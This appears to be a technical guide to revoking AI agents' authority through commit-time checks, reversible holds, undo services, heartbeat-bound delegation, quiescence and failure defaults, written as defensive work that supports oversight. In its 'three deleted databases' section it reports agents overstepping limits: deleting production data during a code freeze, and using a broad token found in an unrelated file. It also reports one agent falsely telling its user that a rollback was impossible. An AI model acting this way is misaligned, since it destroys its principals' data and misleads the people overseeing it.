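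The policy must also list every fact that affects whether an action is valid. Shu changed the circumstances between approval and commit for 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in a security benchmark. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid.

| What the check compares at commit | Invalid actions committed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, approval checked earlier only | 100% |
| The action only | 61% |
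| The authority and related state only | 39% |
| All of these | 0% |

None of the four refused a valid action. But when Shu tested the full check on a wider set of 2,560 attacks written by Zheng and Yang, the check let through 25% of the invalid effects. Most of the failures involved facts that Shu's policy left out, such as where data came from. Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's checker let through 44.5%, though Santos-Grueiro objects that it used a different policy and a different final component. Zheng and Yang's own system stopped every attack, but this is weaker evidence because they designed the attacks alongside it.

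A check that includes too many facts can refuse valid actions. An early version of Shu's check did this because it compared an internal identifier that another program sometimes regenerated without changing anyone's authority. Some of the LangChain refusals had a similar cause. The policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval.

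Finally, only the owner of the service that carries out the action can build the check into it. The shop can do this for its own prices and payments but not for email, which an outside company delivers. Some outside services let a client make a request conditional on a record's version, which catches a changed record but not a withdrawn approval. For the rest, the shop can route every request through its own gateway and check authority as the gateway releases each one. Once the gateway has handed an email to the delivery company, the shop can no longer withhold it.

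## Hold actions in a state that can be undone

A commit-time check stops a payment only if someone has already revoked the authority for it. Suppose one of the shop's worker agents starts paying forged invoices at 10:00 and nobody notices until 10:40. Until then, the payments service finds valid authority at every commit and sends the money. A hold gives the staff time to notice and revoke the agent's authority. The service accepts each payment, waits an hour, and then sends it to the bank only if the agent still has authority.

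Four designs keep an action reversible for a while. They differ in how much has already happened when a revocation arrives.

| Design | What has happened by then | How to reverse it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, then release | The work exists as a draft | Discard the draft | New prices in an unpublished catalog |
| Delayed execution | A timer is running | Cancel the timer | A payment that goes out after an hour |
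| Restorable change | The change is live, but the old version still exists | Restore the old version | A snapshot of the customer database |
| Compensation | The effect has reached someone else | Take a second action that offsets it | A refund |

### Drafts and timers

A worker can write new prices into a draft catalog that customers can't see, and a separate step can publish them. Software teams can similarly install a new version next to the old one before directing any customers to it. In a card payment, the merchant first asks the bank to reserve the money (authorization) and collects it later (capture), so no money moves if the merchant cancels before capture.

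If nobody is watching, a timed payment goes out, while a draft remains unsent. A timer can also have the opposite default. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that rejects a held action if no person responds before the time limit. This default suits deleting a database, but for routine invoices the shop would rather have the payment go out when the timer ends unless someone objects, since approving each one by hand would defeat the purpose of the agent.

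*Kairos* (2026) applies holds to everything an agent does. It moves the decision on whether to allow an effect from when the agent proposes it to when it would become irreversible. The agent's file changes go into a copy that only the agent sees, and its outgoing requests wait at the system boundary while the agent carries on as if they had been sent. If the monitor later refuses a request, it must tell the agent, whose memory still includes an effect that never happened.

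Canceling an action works only if the cancellation reaches whoever carries out the action. *ActWithin* (2026) gives the example of a company that issues paper checks for its customers. After the company cancels a check in its own system, the recipient can still deposit it unless the bank separately stops payment. State auditors found that the City University of New York had made a duplicate payment of $544, which it never recovered, because someone cashed the original check before the stop was in place.

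### Snapshots and old versions

Restoring an old version recovers only what was in the last snapshot. If the shop copies its database every hour, it can lose up to an hour of orders when data is deleted. The shop also has to keep snapshots for longer than it takes to discover damage and restore the data. If it keeps them for seven days and someone notices corrupted stock records eight days after a worker began corrupting them, every remaining snapshot contains the corruption.

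How much a system can undo depends on its access. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, an early design for running agents' actions with an undo function, note that a program with full control of a file system or database can reverse its changes. A program that reaches a mailbox through an ordinary email client has less control. It can copy each email before deleting it, so that the email can be restored, but it cannot take back a sent email. For sent emails, *GoEX* instead limits the damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read emails but not send them.

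### Compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem described the standard method of compensation in *Sagas* (1987). They divided a long piece of database work into steps that commit one at a time, and paired each step with an action that offsets it. If the third step fails after two have committed, the system runs the offsetting actions in reverse order:

step 1 → step 2 → offset step 2 → offset step 1

Undoing an action rarely restores things to how they were. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip and then has to cancel it. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can take back the confirmation email.

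Compensation also requires knowing whether the original action went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in cases where a service carried out a request but its reply was lost. The agents completed 84% of the trials when nothing went wrong. When the reply was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried duplicated the effect in 53% of all trials. The main study used small models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, though the researchers report the same gap with commercial models.

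Three of the twelve workflows used services that support idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognize a repeated request. Agents that sent keys to these services caused no duplicates. The shop should attach a key to every refund as well as every payment, because a retry after a lost reply could otherwise refund the same customer twice.

### How long to hold

Let *T* be the total response time, *H* the length of the hold and *p* the share of problems that the shop is willing to catch too late. The hold is long enough if:

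probability that T > H ≤ p

The shop detects a problem and decides what to do within 40 minutes in 95% of cases, so a one-hour hold covers those cases if the revocation lag is under 20 minutes. To miss only one problem in a hundred, the shop would need to know the 99th percentile, which would take about 300 observed problems to estimate.

A hold still reduces the loss when the response comes too late, because the most recent payments are still waiting. If a worker pays forged invoices at a steady rate:

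money lost = payments per minute × average amount × (T − H), or zero if T is less than H

Suppose the worker pays one forged $400 invoice a minute.

| Total response time | Lost without a hold | Lost with a one-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 41 minutes | $16,400 | $0 |
| 90 minutes | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 hours | $72,000 | $48,000 |

The hold saves at most an hour's worth of payments, which here is $24,000. The shop still needs a cap on the total in case it responds more slowly.

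Revoking near the end of a hold may not work. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) has an example on a blockchain, a shared ledger that records transactions in numbered blocks. An agent submits a $50,000 trade, which the system holds for 64 blocks. The owner submits a revocation five blocks later. It needs about 20 blocks to become final, so it takes effect around block 25 and the system refuses the trade. If she had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final around block 70, six blocks after the end of the hold. The last moment to decide is therefore:

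latest decision = length of hold − revocation lag

For the trade, that is block 44. For the shop's payments, it is 45 minutes if the payments service accepts evidence of authority up to 15 minutes old, and 59 minutes if it accepts evidence only up to one minute old.

The service has to check authority again before it releases a held action, and it can't use the token that came with the request. A 15-minute token expires long before a one-hour hold ends, so the service would refuse every legitimate payment if it rechecked the token, and ignoring the expiry wouldn't reveal whether authority had been revoked. The service should instead check with the issuer that the underlying grant is still in force, or require recent confirmation that it is.

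The hold delays every legitimate payment by an hour. At one payment a minute, 60 are waiting at any time. Suppliers who expect their money within 30 days won't mind an hour's delay, but a customer waiting for a password reset will. The shop can therefore vary the hold, for example one hour for known suppliers and a day for the first payment to a new bank account. If it also holds large sums for longer, it should apply the threshold to the total for each payee, because an attacker could otherwise split one large payment into many small ones.

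Response times also vary over the day. A one-hour hold that starts at 2 a.m. may end before anyone is awake to read an alert. The shop can release payments only during staffed hours, or measure its response-time percentiles separately for nights and weekends.

### Systems that hold agents' actions

Several research systems put these designs between an agent and its tools. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction:

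1. The agent's file changes go into a separate copy, which the agent can read back as if they were real.
2. Its emails, messages and requests to other services go into an outbox.
3. When the task ends, Cordon checks all of these together against the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the policy.
4. If they pass, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both.

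Checking the whole task catches problems that no single step reveals. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command that would have deleted many files in a folder where it was allowed to work. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files, would have permitted this. Cordon counted the pending deletions, found that they exceeded the policy's limit and discarded them.

In a test of 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent caused the harm in every one. Programs imitating existing types of defense stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the same team wrote the workflows, the policy and the imitation defenses. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

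In 15 trials of scripted mistakes, Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the interrupted task could continue every time. The restore command of Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files. Adding a cleanup command allowed the task to continue in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failed because Git did not restore a changed file permission.

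Atomix sorts actions by whether their effects are reversible. It lets reversible actions, such as hotel bookings, go ahead and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, and reports them to the agent as queued. Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with other methods in 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, for instance because a later step failed.

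| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix, email held until the task commits | 0 |
| Atomix, email given the wrong label | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older transaction methods matched Atomix's zero, but only after the researchers wrote code to adapt them to email. The last row matters most to an engineer because a single wrong label disabled the hold. Someone has to classify each tool correctly, and the shop should treat any unclassified tool as irreversible.

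A system that holds several actions together can still fail partway through releasing them. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, if Atomix releases two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent, and the system can only record what went out.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found only one study of how such reliability methods perform for agent applications in production.

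### Effects that spread during the hold

Customers can see a change even if it can be undone, so they can order at a wrong price until someone restores the old one. Making the change in a draft catalog first avoids this.

Other companies may also act on a provisional state. A supplier who sees that the shop has reserved money for an order may ship the goods, only to find that the reservation has lapsed. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a design for purchases by agents, prevents this by fixing the order in which holds end. The buyer's money sits in escrow, where neither side can take it without meeting set conditions, while the seller reserves the stock. The deadlines must fall in this order, with a safety margin between them:

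last instruction to deliver < end of the hold on the money < end of the hold on the stock

If the escrow ends at 11:00, the deadline for instructing delivery might be 10:50 and the stock reservation might end at 11:05. After 10:50 the system refuses to deliver, even though the stock is still reserved. The gaps between these times are needed because the escrow and the seller's system run on separate clocks.

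The shop can't take back information once an outsider has it, but it can hold information before it leaves. The email or file that a worker produces from a customer's record can wait in an outbox, even though the read can't wait. Chen and colleagues' Cordon tracks which results derive from which sources, so it can block a message that summarizes a secret without quoting it. Holding the output gives the staff time to respond to a bad read, provided the worker has no other way to send data out.

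### Three deleted databases

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts three accidents in which coding agents deleted a company's live data.

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent on the Replit platform. The agent deleted the application's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the founder had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data.

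In February 2026, an agent was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, a data science community. It ran a command that destroys everything listed in a configuration file, and the file was out of date. The command deleted the production database on Amazon's cloud along with its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff could access but the customer could not.

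In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credential problem while working on a test system. It found a token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the production database and the company's backups. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its interface to delay deletions.

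A seven-day delay would have made the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS easy to reverse, as long as the agent's credentials didn't allow it to end the delay early. The customers' own snapshots and backups gave no protection because the command that deleted the data also deleted them. The backups that survived were the providers' private copies, which the agent couldn't reach. The customers were lucky that these copies existed, and an engineer shouldn't depend on them.

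The Replit case also shows that an agent is an unreliable source on what can be restored. The shop's staff should inspect the snapshots directly and practice restoring from them before they need to.

A delay that the service enforces is more reliable than an instruction telling the agent to wait. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw that purged a Meta safety director's emails, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. She believes the agent lost this instruction when it summarized its conversation history.

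### Who may undo

If the shop revokes the agent's authority halfway through a price update, the agent can't finish the update or restore the old prices, because both require permission to change prices. Giving the permission back so the agent can restore them would defeat the revocation. The shop therefore needs a separate undo service with its own authority.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents that repair faults in cloud systems undo their changes. One agent makes changes, and a separate undo agent reverses them if they make the system worse. STRATUS saves each change on a stack with the state that preceded it, and the undo agent starts with the most recent. STRATUS refuses any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also limits each attempt to 20 commands to keep down the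 number that may need to be reversed.

Undoing failed attempts made the repairs more successful as well as safer. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying, three when it retried without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. Retrying without undoing helped little because each failure left the system in a worse condition for the next attempt. The exact figures mean little with only 13 problems, but the difference is large. The safety guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which the researchers concede is hard for an application's internal data and for effects on outside systems.

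The undo service needs limits too, since an attacker who controls it could reverse legitimate changes or send refunds to their own account. In the shop, it should be able to restore only values that the price service has recorded and refund only the account that made the original payment. The agent should not have permission to edit those records, shorten a hold or delete a snapshot.

Undo can also destroy other people's work. Suppose an agent cuts a price from $50 to $5 at 10:00, and an employee corrects it to $45 at 10:10. If the undo service restores $50 at 10:20, it erases the correction. The service should restore the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. Otherwise, it should ask a person. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), a study of 50 programs that run agents, reports a loss of this kind in the coding assistant Aider, where a user ran the undo command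 to remove a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes.

Agents often leave work half done even when their access hasn't been revoked. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) describes an agent-written program that adds an item to a cart, creates an address and then fails to place the order. The first two changes remain, but the agent sees only an error message. In 70.6% of such cases, agents rewrote the program and repeated the completed changes. This is another reason to leave the cleanup to a service that records each change.

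The shop can avoid most of the problem with the price update by having the workers prepare the whole catalog as a draft and publishing it in one step. A revocation before publication leaves all the old prices in place. If the revocation comes later, the new prices are all in effect, and the undo service can restore the whole previous catalog.

The record of changes has to include what other agents did on the first agent's behalf. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* describes a user who told Kilo Code, another coding assistant, to revert its work. Kilo Code reversed the main agent's edits but left the sub-agents' edits in place.

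## Reach delegated agents and work already under way

Suppose the head of finance revokes the shop agent's authority at 10:05, and an administrator shuts down the agent's process a few seconds later. Three things the agent started can still go ahead without it. One of its workers keeps paying invoices, because it runs on another machine and has its own token. A refund that the agent requested at 10:03 is still in a queue. A timer that the agent set earlier that morning will email 3,000 customers at noon.

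### What a stop command leaves running

Most agent toolkits offer some way to stop a task, but few guarantee that the work ends. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several common toolkits and protocols, including these four:

| System | What an operator can stop | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents | One task at a time | The task itself, since the cancellation may fail |
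| MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools | One request or task | The work, since the receiver may ignore the cancellation |
| Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent toolkit | A group of cooperating agents | Agents that have already received their messages |
| CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents | Nothing, though developers can limit time and steps | The whole run, until it reaches a limit |

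A2A has no command that cancels all tasks at once, so an operator with ten workers has to list their tasks and cancel them one by one. Some toolkits can block an action before it happens, but *Airlock* found that these checks run inside the agent's own program and never in the service that carries out the action.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured such controls and found that some work continued after a cancellation or timeout, and that some actions by an agent's siblings still went through. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the agent's program that blocks every action from a canceled run, much as a storage server rejects a write with an old fencing token.

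### Tie each worker's credential to a heartbeat

The gate still has to learn that someone has canceled the run. Deochake proposes a design that works without that message. A worker's credential is valid only while its parent agent keeps sending a *heartbeat*, a signed message that goes out at regular intervals. With a ten-second interval, the design works like this:

1. When the agent creates a worker, it gives the worker its own key and a credential that names the agent's heartbeat key.
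2. Every ten seconds, the agent signs the number of the current interval and sends the result to all its workers.
3. When the worker makes a call, the service sends it a random number. The worker signs that number together with its latest heartbeat and sends back the result as proof.
4. The service uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is at most three intervals old. It also verifies both signatures and checks that the worker's credential names this agent's key.

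The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the agent's public heartbeat key, so the check works even when the service can't reach the issuer. This resembles a lease, except that the service can check the renewal by itself.

Suppose the agent signs its last heartbeat for the interval from 10:05:00 to 10:05:10. The service accepts that heartbeat until 10:05:40. If the agent stops at 10:05:00, just after signing, its workers keep their access for 40 seconds. If it stops at 10:05:09, they keep it for 31. The general limit is:

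W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

W is how long a worker can use its credential after the agent stops, Wmax is the maximum heartbeat age the service accepts (30 seconds here), Δh is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the clock error. One second of clock error raises the limit on W to 41 seconds. With these settings, Deochake measured delays of 39.2 and 40 seconds when the clocks agreed, and 70 seconds when the service's clock was 30 seconds behind. In another test, he told a worker to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The worker did so, but once its heartbeat was too old, all ten of its calls failed.

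Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. The improvement falls to 7.5-fold against a five-minute certificate and to 1.5-fold against the one-minute tokens that the shop's payments service requires, where it means 8,000 leftover calls at full speed instead of 12,000. Heartbeats have a clearer advantage in workload, because the agent signs one message per interval for any number of workers, while short-lived tokens require the issuer to serve each worker separately.

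Checking heartbeats added 0.71% to the time that agents running on GPT-4o-mini took to finish five programming and database tasks. The increase was small because each model call took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds, while the check took about 6.5 milliseconds. For a shop worker that makes a call every 50 milliseconds, the same check would take up 13% of that interval. A version written in Rust takes 0.26 milliseconds.

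Lost heartbeats can cause services to refuse legitimate workers. Deochake simulated 100 workers over 100 intervals. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A running worker is refused only after missing four heartbeats in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Most of the remaining refusals probably came from workers that missed their first heartbeat and had nothing to present. In a longer run, the rate should therefore be closer to 0.01%, as long as losses are independent.

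How the heartbeats travel can matter more than the loss rate. In a simulation where each agent passed heartbeats on to three random peers, about 11% of the agents never received any.

### Who sends the heartbeat

Anyone who steals the agent's heartbeat key can keep the workers running after the agent has stopped. The issuer then has to tell every service over the network to reject the key, so the offline guarantee no longer holds. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware that won't release it.

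Secure hardware doesn't help if a hijacked agent keeps running and requesting signatures from it. The design assumes that an operator can shut the agent down, but the operator may not be able to reach the machine it runs on. The shop can avoid this by having the issuer sign the heartbeats for each grant. The head of finance could then stop the heartbeats by revoking the grant, whatever the agent does.

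In Deochake's scheme, a parent revokes a single worker by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all the workers receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded worker could copy it from another worker and pass every check. The issuer can prevent this by signing a separate heartbeat for each worker.

Two of the options he describes also need care:

- **Heartbeats signed in advance.** Giving workers the next three heartbeats early cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01% in the simulation. It also lets them carry on for another 30 seconds after the agent stops, which raises the limit from 40 to 70 seconds. An operator can cut this short by replacing the heartbeat key, but only over a working network.
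- **Tokens that last 24 hours.** He suggests these because the heartbeat decides when access really ends. A service that checks the token but forgets the heartbeat would accept a revoked worker for up to a day. The shop should keep its 15-minute tokens, so that a missed check does less damage.

### Does the delay grow with each level?

A worker may create helpers, which may create more helpers. Deochake proves his limit only for one parent and one child. Whether it holds for longer chains depends on which heartbeats the service checks.

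If the service checks only the direct parent's heartbeat, the delay can grow with each level of delegation. When the shop agent stops, its workers lose access within 40 seconds. A well-behaved worker then stops sending heartbeats to its helpers, which lose access up to 40 seconds later. The helpers may therefore keep access for 80 seconds after the shop agent stops, and the next level for 120. A hijacked worker could keep its helpers running indefinitely by continuing to send heartbeats.

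If the service instead checks a heartbeat from every agent in the chain, every agent below the stopped one loses access within the same 40 seconds, at any depth, but the service has to verify more signatures as the chain gets longer. Deochake's published algorithm checks only the direct parent's heartbeat, but he writes that the number of signatures grows with depth, which suggests that his software checks the whole chain.

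His test results also suggest this. He built a hierarchy of 49 agents, with one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. He chose settings that gave a limit of 20 seconds and then stopped the top agent. The last coordinator and the last worker each lost access after 16.0 seconds, and the last sub-worker after 15.4. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent kept its access for 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8, which he counts as a pass. A reviewer should ask to see this test run at the depth the system uses, including a middle agent that refuses to stop.

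An agent that was offline during a revocation can later try to use a permission it should have lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe a grandchild agent that stored a permission, missed the revocation of its grandparent and then presented the permission. They propose that the service check the agent's entire line of descent against the list of revoked grants at every action.

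### Revoke one delegation at a time

Revoking everything below an agent can also go too far. Suppose the customer service team's own agent uses the same email worker as the operations agent, and that worker passes foreign-language messages to a translation agent. If the head of finance revokes the operations agent, customer service should still be able to answer its customers, including those who write in other languages.

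Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, solve this by revoking a single delegation, such as "the operations agent lets the email worker send email", instead of an agent or a token. They draw each delegation as an arrow from parent to child. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from someone entitled to grant that authority. When somebody revokes a delegation *e*:

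agents that lose authority = agents reachable with *e* − agents reachable without *e*

In the shop, nothing below the operations agent loses authority, because the email worker and the translation agent are both still connected to customer service by delegations. A *cascade*, which revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation, would stop them both.

Cascades can also miss agents. If the translation agent belongs to another company and depends entirely on the operations agent, it should lose its authority too, but a cascade that covers only the shop's own records would not reach it.

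Liu and colleagues tested these rules on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. In all 320 revocations where the agent had a second valid parent, their method kept the agent and the cascade revoked it. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organization, a cascade limited to one organization missed at least one agent.

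These scores follow from the definitions, since the researchers marked each method against their own rule. They also ran each combination 20 times with almost no variation, so the 320 revocations amount to about 16 different ones. A more informative finding is that agents with several parents seem to be common, appearing in 13 of the 25 combinations and in 31 of 47 workflow graphs extracted from other people's published applications.

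When several delegations are revoked at once, the software should remove all the revoked arrows before checking which agents are still reachable. Suppose the shop revokes both delegations to the email worker, and its software evaluates them separately. Each time, the software finds that the worker has another parent, so it revokes nobody. In random graphs, evaluating simultaneous revocations separately left at least one agent with authority it should have lost in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets.

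The rule fits only cases where either parent's permission is enough. If a payment needs approval from both finance and the warehouse, losing one approval should stop it, so the shop has to record whether each grant needs one parent's permission or both. *VERA* also doesn't cover how news of a revocation reaches the services. Heartbeats could signal a revocation if each delegation had its own.

If the email worker keeps its second grant, it could use customer service's permission to send any messages it still has from the operations agent. Every job therefore needs a record of the grant it runs under.

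### When every stop signal succeeds and the job still runs

Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that can be applied to the shop. The operations agent asks the payments service to reserve $2,000 for a supplier, then queues a job for a worker, shared with another team, to turn the reservation into a payment. The administrator now cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and shuts down its process. All three steps succeed, but the job is still in the queue. The worker picks it up and pays the supplier using its own valid credential.

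| What the administrator sees | What it shows | What can still act |
|---|---|---|
| The task service confirms the cancellation | The service received the request and may have acted on it | Sub-tasks, queued messages, reservations |
| The issuer confirms the token's revocation | The issuer no longer considers that token valid | Other credentials that the agent obtained with it, jobs that services have already accepted |
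| The process has exited | One program has stopped on one machine | Remote workers, timers, retries |

Shutting down the shared worker would prevent the payment but also stop the other team's work. Heartbeats won't prevent the payment if the payments service checks them only when it accepts a request and not again before it sends the money.

### Establish that the old grant can do nothing more

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for establishing that a revoked grant can no longer cause any new effect. They call this state *quiescence*. If the grant is number 7, the steps are:

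1. **Retire the grant.** The issuer permanently records that grant 7 has ended and stops issuing or extending anything under it. In the same step, it fixes the list of services that work under grant 7 could reach, and the list of messages already sent under it.
2. **Fence every service.** Each service on the list starts refusing anything that depends on grant 7. The fences go up at different moments, so some services will accept more work in the meantime. Each service uses the order of its own log to decide what came before its fence, and it issues a signed receipt for every such action that was still open at the retirement or that it accepted afterward.
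3. **Deal with the remaining work.** Each service looks for tasks, timers, retries and stored credentials that depend on grant 7 and closes them. It may move a job to another grant, but only after a new authorization decision, and the job itself may not change.
4. **Account for messages between services.** Every message has a unique number. For each one sent, there must be exactly one record of how it ended: a service accepted it, a fence stopped it or it expired.
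5. **Combine the reports.** A separate program checks the evidence from all the services and gives a verdict.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Suppose the task service sends a payment request and then reports that it has no work left. The payments service hasn't received the request yet, so it reports the same. Both reports are true, but the payment request is still in transit.

There are three possible verdicts:

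- **Quiescent:** every service has a fence, and the program can account for all the old work.
- **Not quiescent:** the program has found work that can still act, or an action that a service accepted after its fence.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, but the program has found no live work.

A service that doesn't answer can't count as stopped, because waiting longer never changes an indeterminate verdict to a quiescent one. A quiescent verdict doesn't reverse earlier actions, so payments sent before the fence still need compensation. Work under other grants also continues.

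The researchers tested the procedure in 17 scripted cases on one computer, without real outside services. In the central cases, a worker scheduled an action, confirmed its cancellation, and then attempted it anyway.

| What the researchers did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Canceled the task and retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Canceled the task, retired the grant and fenced the service | 2 | Refused |
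| Did the same, then reloaded the records after a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Did the same, with a second process that had loaded the records before the revocation | 1 | Refused |

The first three rows differ only in what the researchers did after the worker scheduled the action, so the fence must have caused the refusal. Retiring the grant prevented new permissions, but the service still accepted an action scheduled under the earlier permission. In two other cases, the researchers withheld evidence from a service, and the verdict was correctly indeterminate. The tests are weak evidence of how often late actions happen in practice, because the researchers chose the cases and the expected results.

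The verdict covers only the services on the list. If a developer set up a nightly script that pays overdue invoices and never registered it, the procedure will not check it. Zhu and Wang explicitly assume that the list is complete, that every service reports honestly, and that nothing can bypass the fences.

Some providers can't take part. For example, the company that delivers the shop's email may offer no way to list or block unsent messages. The shop then can't see whether the provider still holds a delayed message, and Zhu and Wang prove that no procedure can always tell, so the verdict has to stay indeterminate. The shop can improve on this by placing the fence at its own gateway, which releases the emails.

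The shop may not need signed certificates for its handful of services. It can get much of the benefit by storing the grant number with every queued job, timer and reservation, and having each service check that number when the job runs. The refund from 10:03 and the emails scheduled for noon would then fail. After a revocation, staff can search every service for the old number to find any remaining work.

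If a supplier has dealt with the agent before and has not heard that the agent's authority has ended, it may still be legally entitled to rely on the agent's orders. The shop should therefore notify every supplier the agent has dealt with when it revokes the authority, and record when it told each one.

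## Decide what happens when authority cannot be confirmed

Suppose the shop's issuer crashes at 14:00. The payments service checks whether the agent may still pay suppliers and gets no reply. It can't tell whether the head of finance revoked the agent's authority a minute earlier or nothing has changed since the morning. Heartbeats have the same problem, because, as Deochake notes, a broken network between a parent agent and its workers looks exactly like a revocation to a service.

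The service still has to do something with the next request, and it has four options:

| Response | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Fail closed | The payments service refuses every request until the issuer answers |
| Fail open | The payments service accepts any request with a genuine token, as if the issuer had approved it |
| Continue in a reduced mode | The stock service still answers lookups, but nobody can pay suppliers |
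| Stop safely | A warehouse robot puts down its load, leaves the aisle and switches off |

Programmers sometimes make a service fail open by accident. If the code that calls the issuer catches a timeout, logs it and carries on with the request, the service fails open even if it was designed to fail closed. A reviewer should test for this by blocking the connection to the issuer and watching what each service does.

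### Denial by default

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They called this principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They reasoned that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed.

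A service that relies only on revocation notices accepts any otherwise valid credential until it is told to reject it, so it fails open when the notices stop arriving, even if nobody decided that it should. Leases and heartbeats fail closed because access continues only while renewals or signals keep arriving.

### Whoever can block the check keeps the authority

A service that fails open lets an attacker cancel a revocation without forging a signature or stealing a new key. If a hijacked worker can flood the issuer with requests until the issuer stops answering, the payments service will keep accepting the worker's revoked token.

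For years, many web browsers accepted a site's certificate when the status check got no answer, a policy known as soft-fail. On his blog, ImperialViolet (2012), Adam Langley of Google compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He explained that someone who uses a stolen certificate to impersonate a site has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can usually block the status check too.

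Langley considered two exceptions. In the first, an attacker intercepts traffic to the site but misses the status check. Langley thought such an attacker would probably control a large part of the network and could divert the check too. In the second, an attacker close to the site's server might be unable to block the check, so it could work, but that attacker could also obtain new certificates for the site from other authorities.

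Certificate authorities disagreed. In *Certificate lifetimes*, a message to the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, Markham (2017) quotes Kirk Hall, who asked browser makers to turn soft-fail checks back on. Hall argued that even if 10% of checks got no answer, the other 90% would still warn users about revoked certificates. Markham, who worked at Mozilla, replied with Langley's comparison of soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

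Hall's arithmetic is right if checks fail at random. For example, checking would protect users from a site that keeps using a revoked certificate out of neglect. But the 90% measures how often the check works under ordinary conditions, and an attacker who controls the connection can make every check fail for the targeted user.

Supporters of soft-fail had a better argument, which Langley describes in ImperialViolet (2014). A browser might download a list of revoked certificates while nobody is attacking, then use it later on a hostile network, when the attacker can no longer block the download. This protects the user only if the authority published the revocation before the last download, so it does little against a recently stolen key. The shop's services get the same partial protection if they store every notice they receive. A service that loses contact with the issuer should never discard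 revocations it has already received.

### The case against failing closed

Refusing every request can also cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder classed an intruder preventing legitimate users from reaching their information as a security violation, whether the intruder crashes the system or fires a bullet into the computer. If every service in the shop fails closed, anyone who can overload the issuer can shut down the shop without stealing a credential.

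No attacker is needed either. On June 12, 2025, a fault in Google's authorization system stopped much of Google Cloud. Google's incident report, which the booking company Ventrata copied in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a component called Service Control. It checks that each request is authorized and meets policies such as quotas, which limit how much of a service a customer can use. The fault developed in these steps:

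1. On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check. The new code had no proper error handling, and nothing triggered it during the gradual rollout.
2. At about 10:45 on June 12, someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds.
3. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Requests that depended on it failed.

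Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's preliminary report, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), put the whole incident at three hours.

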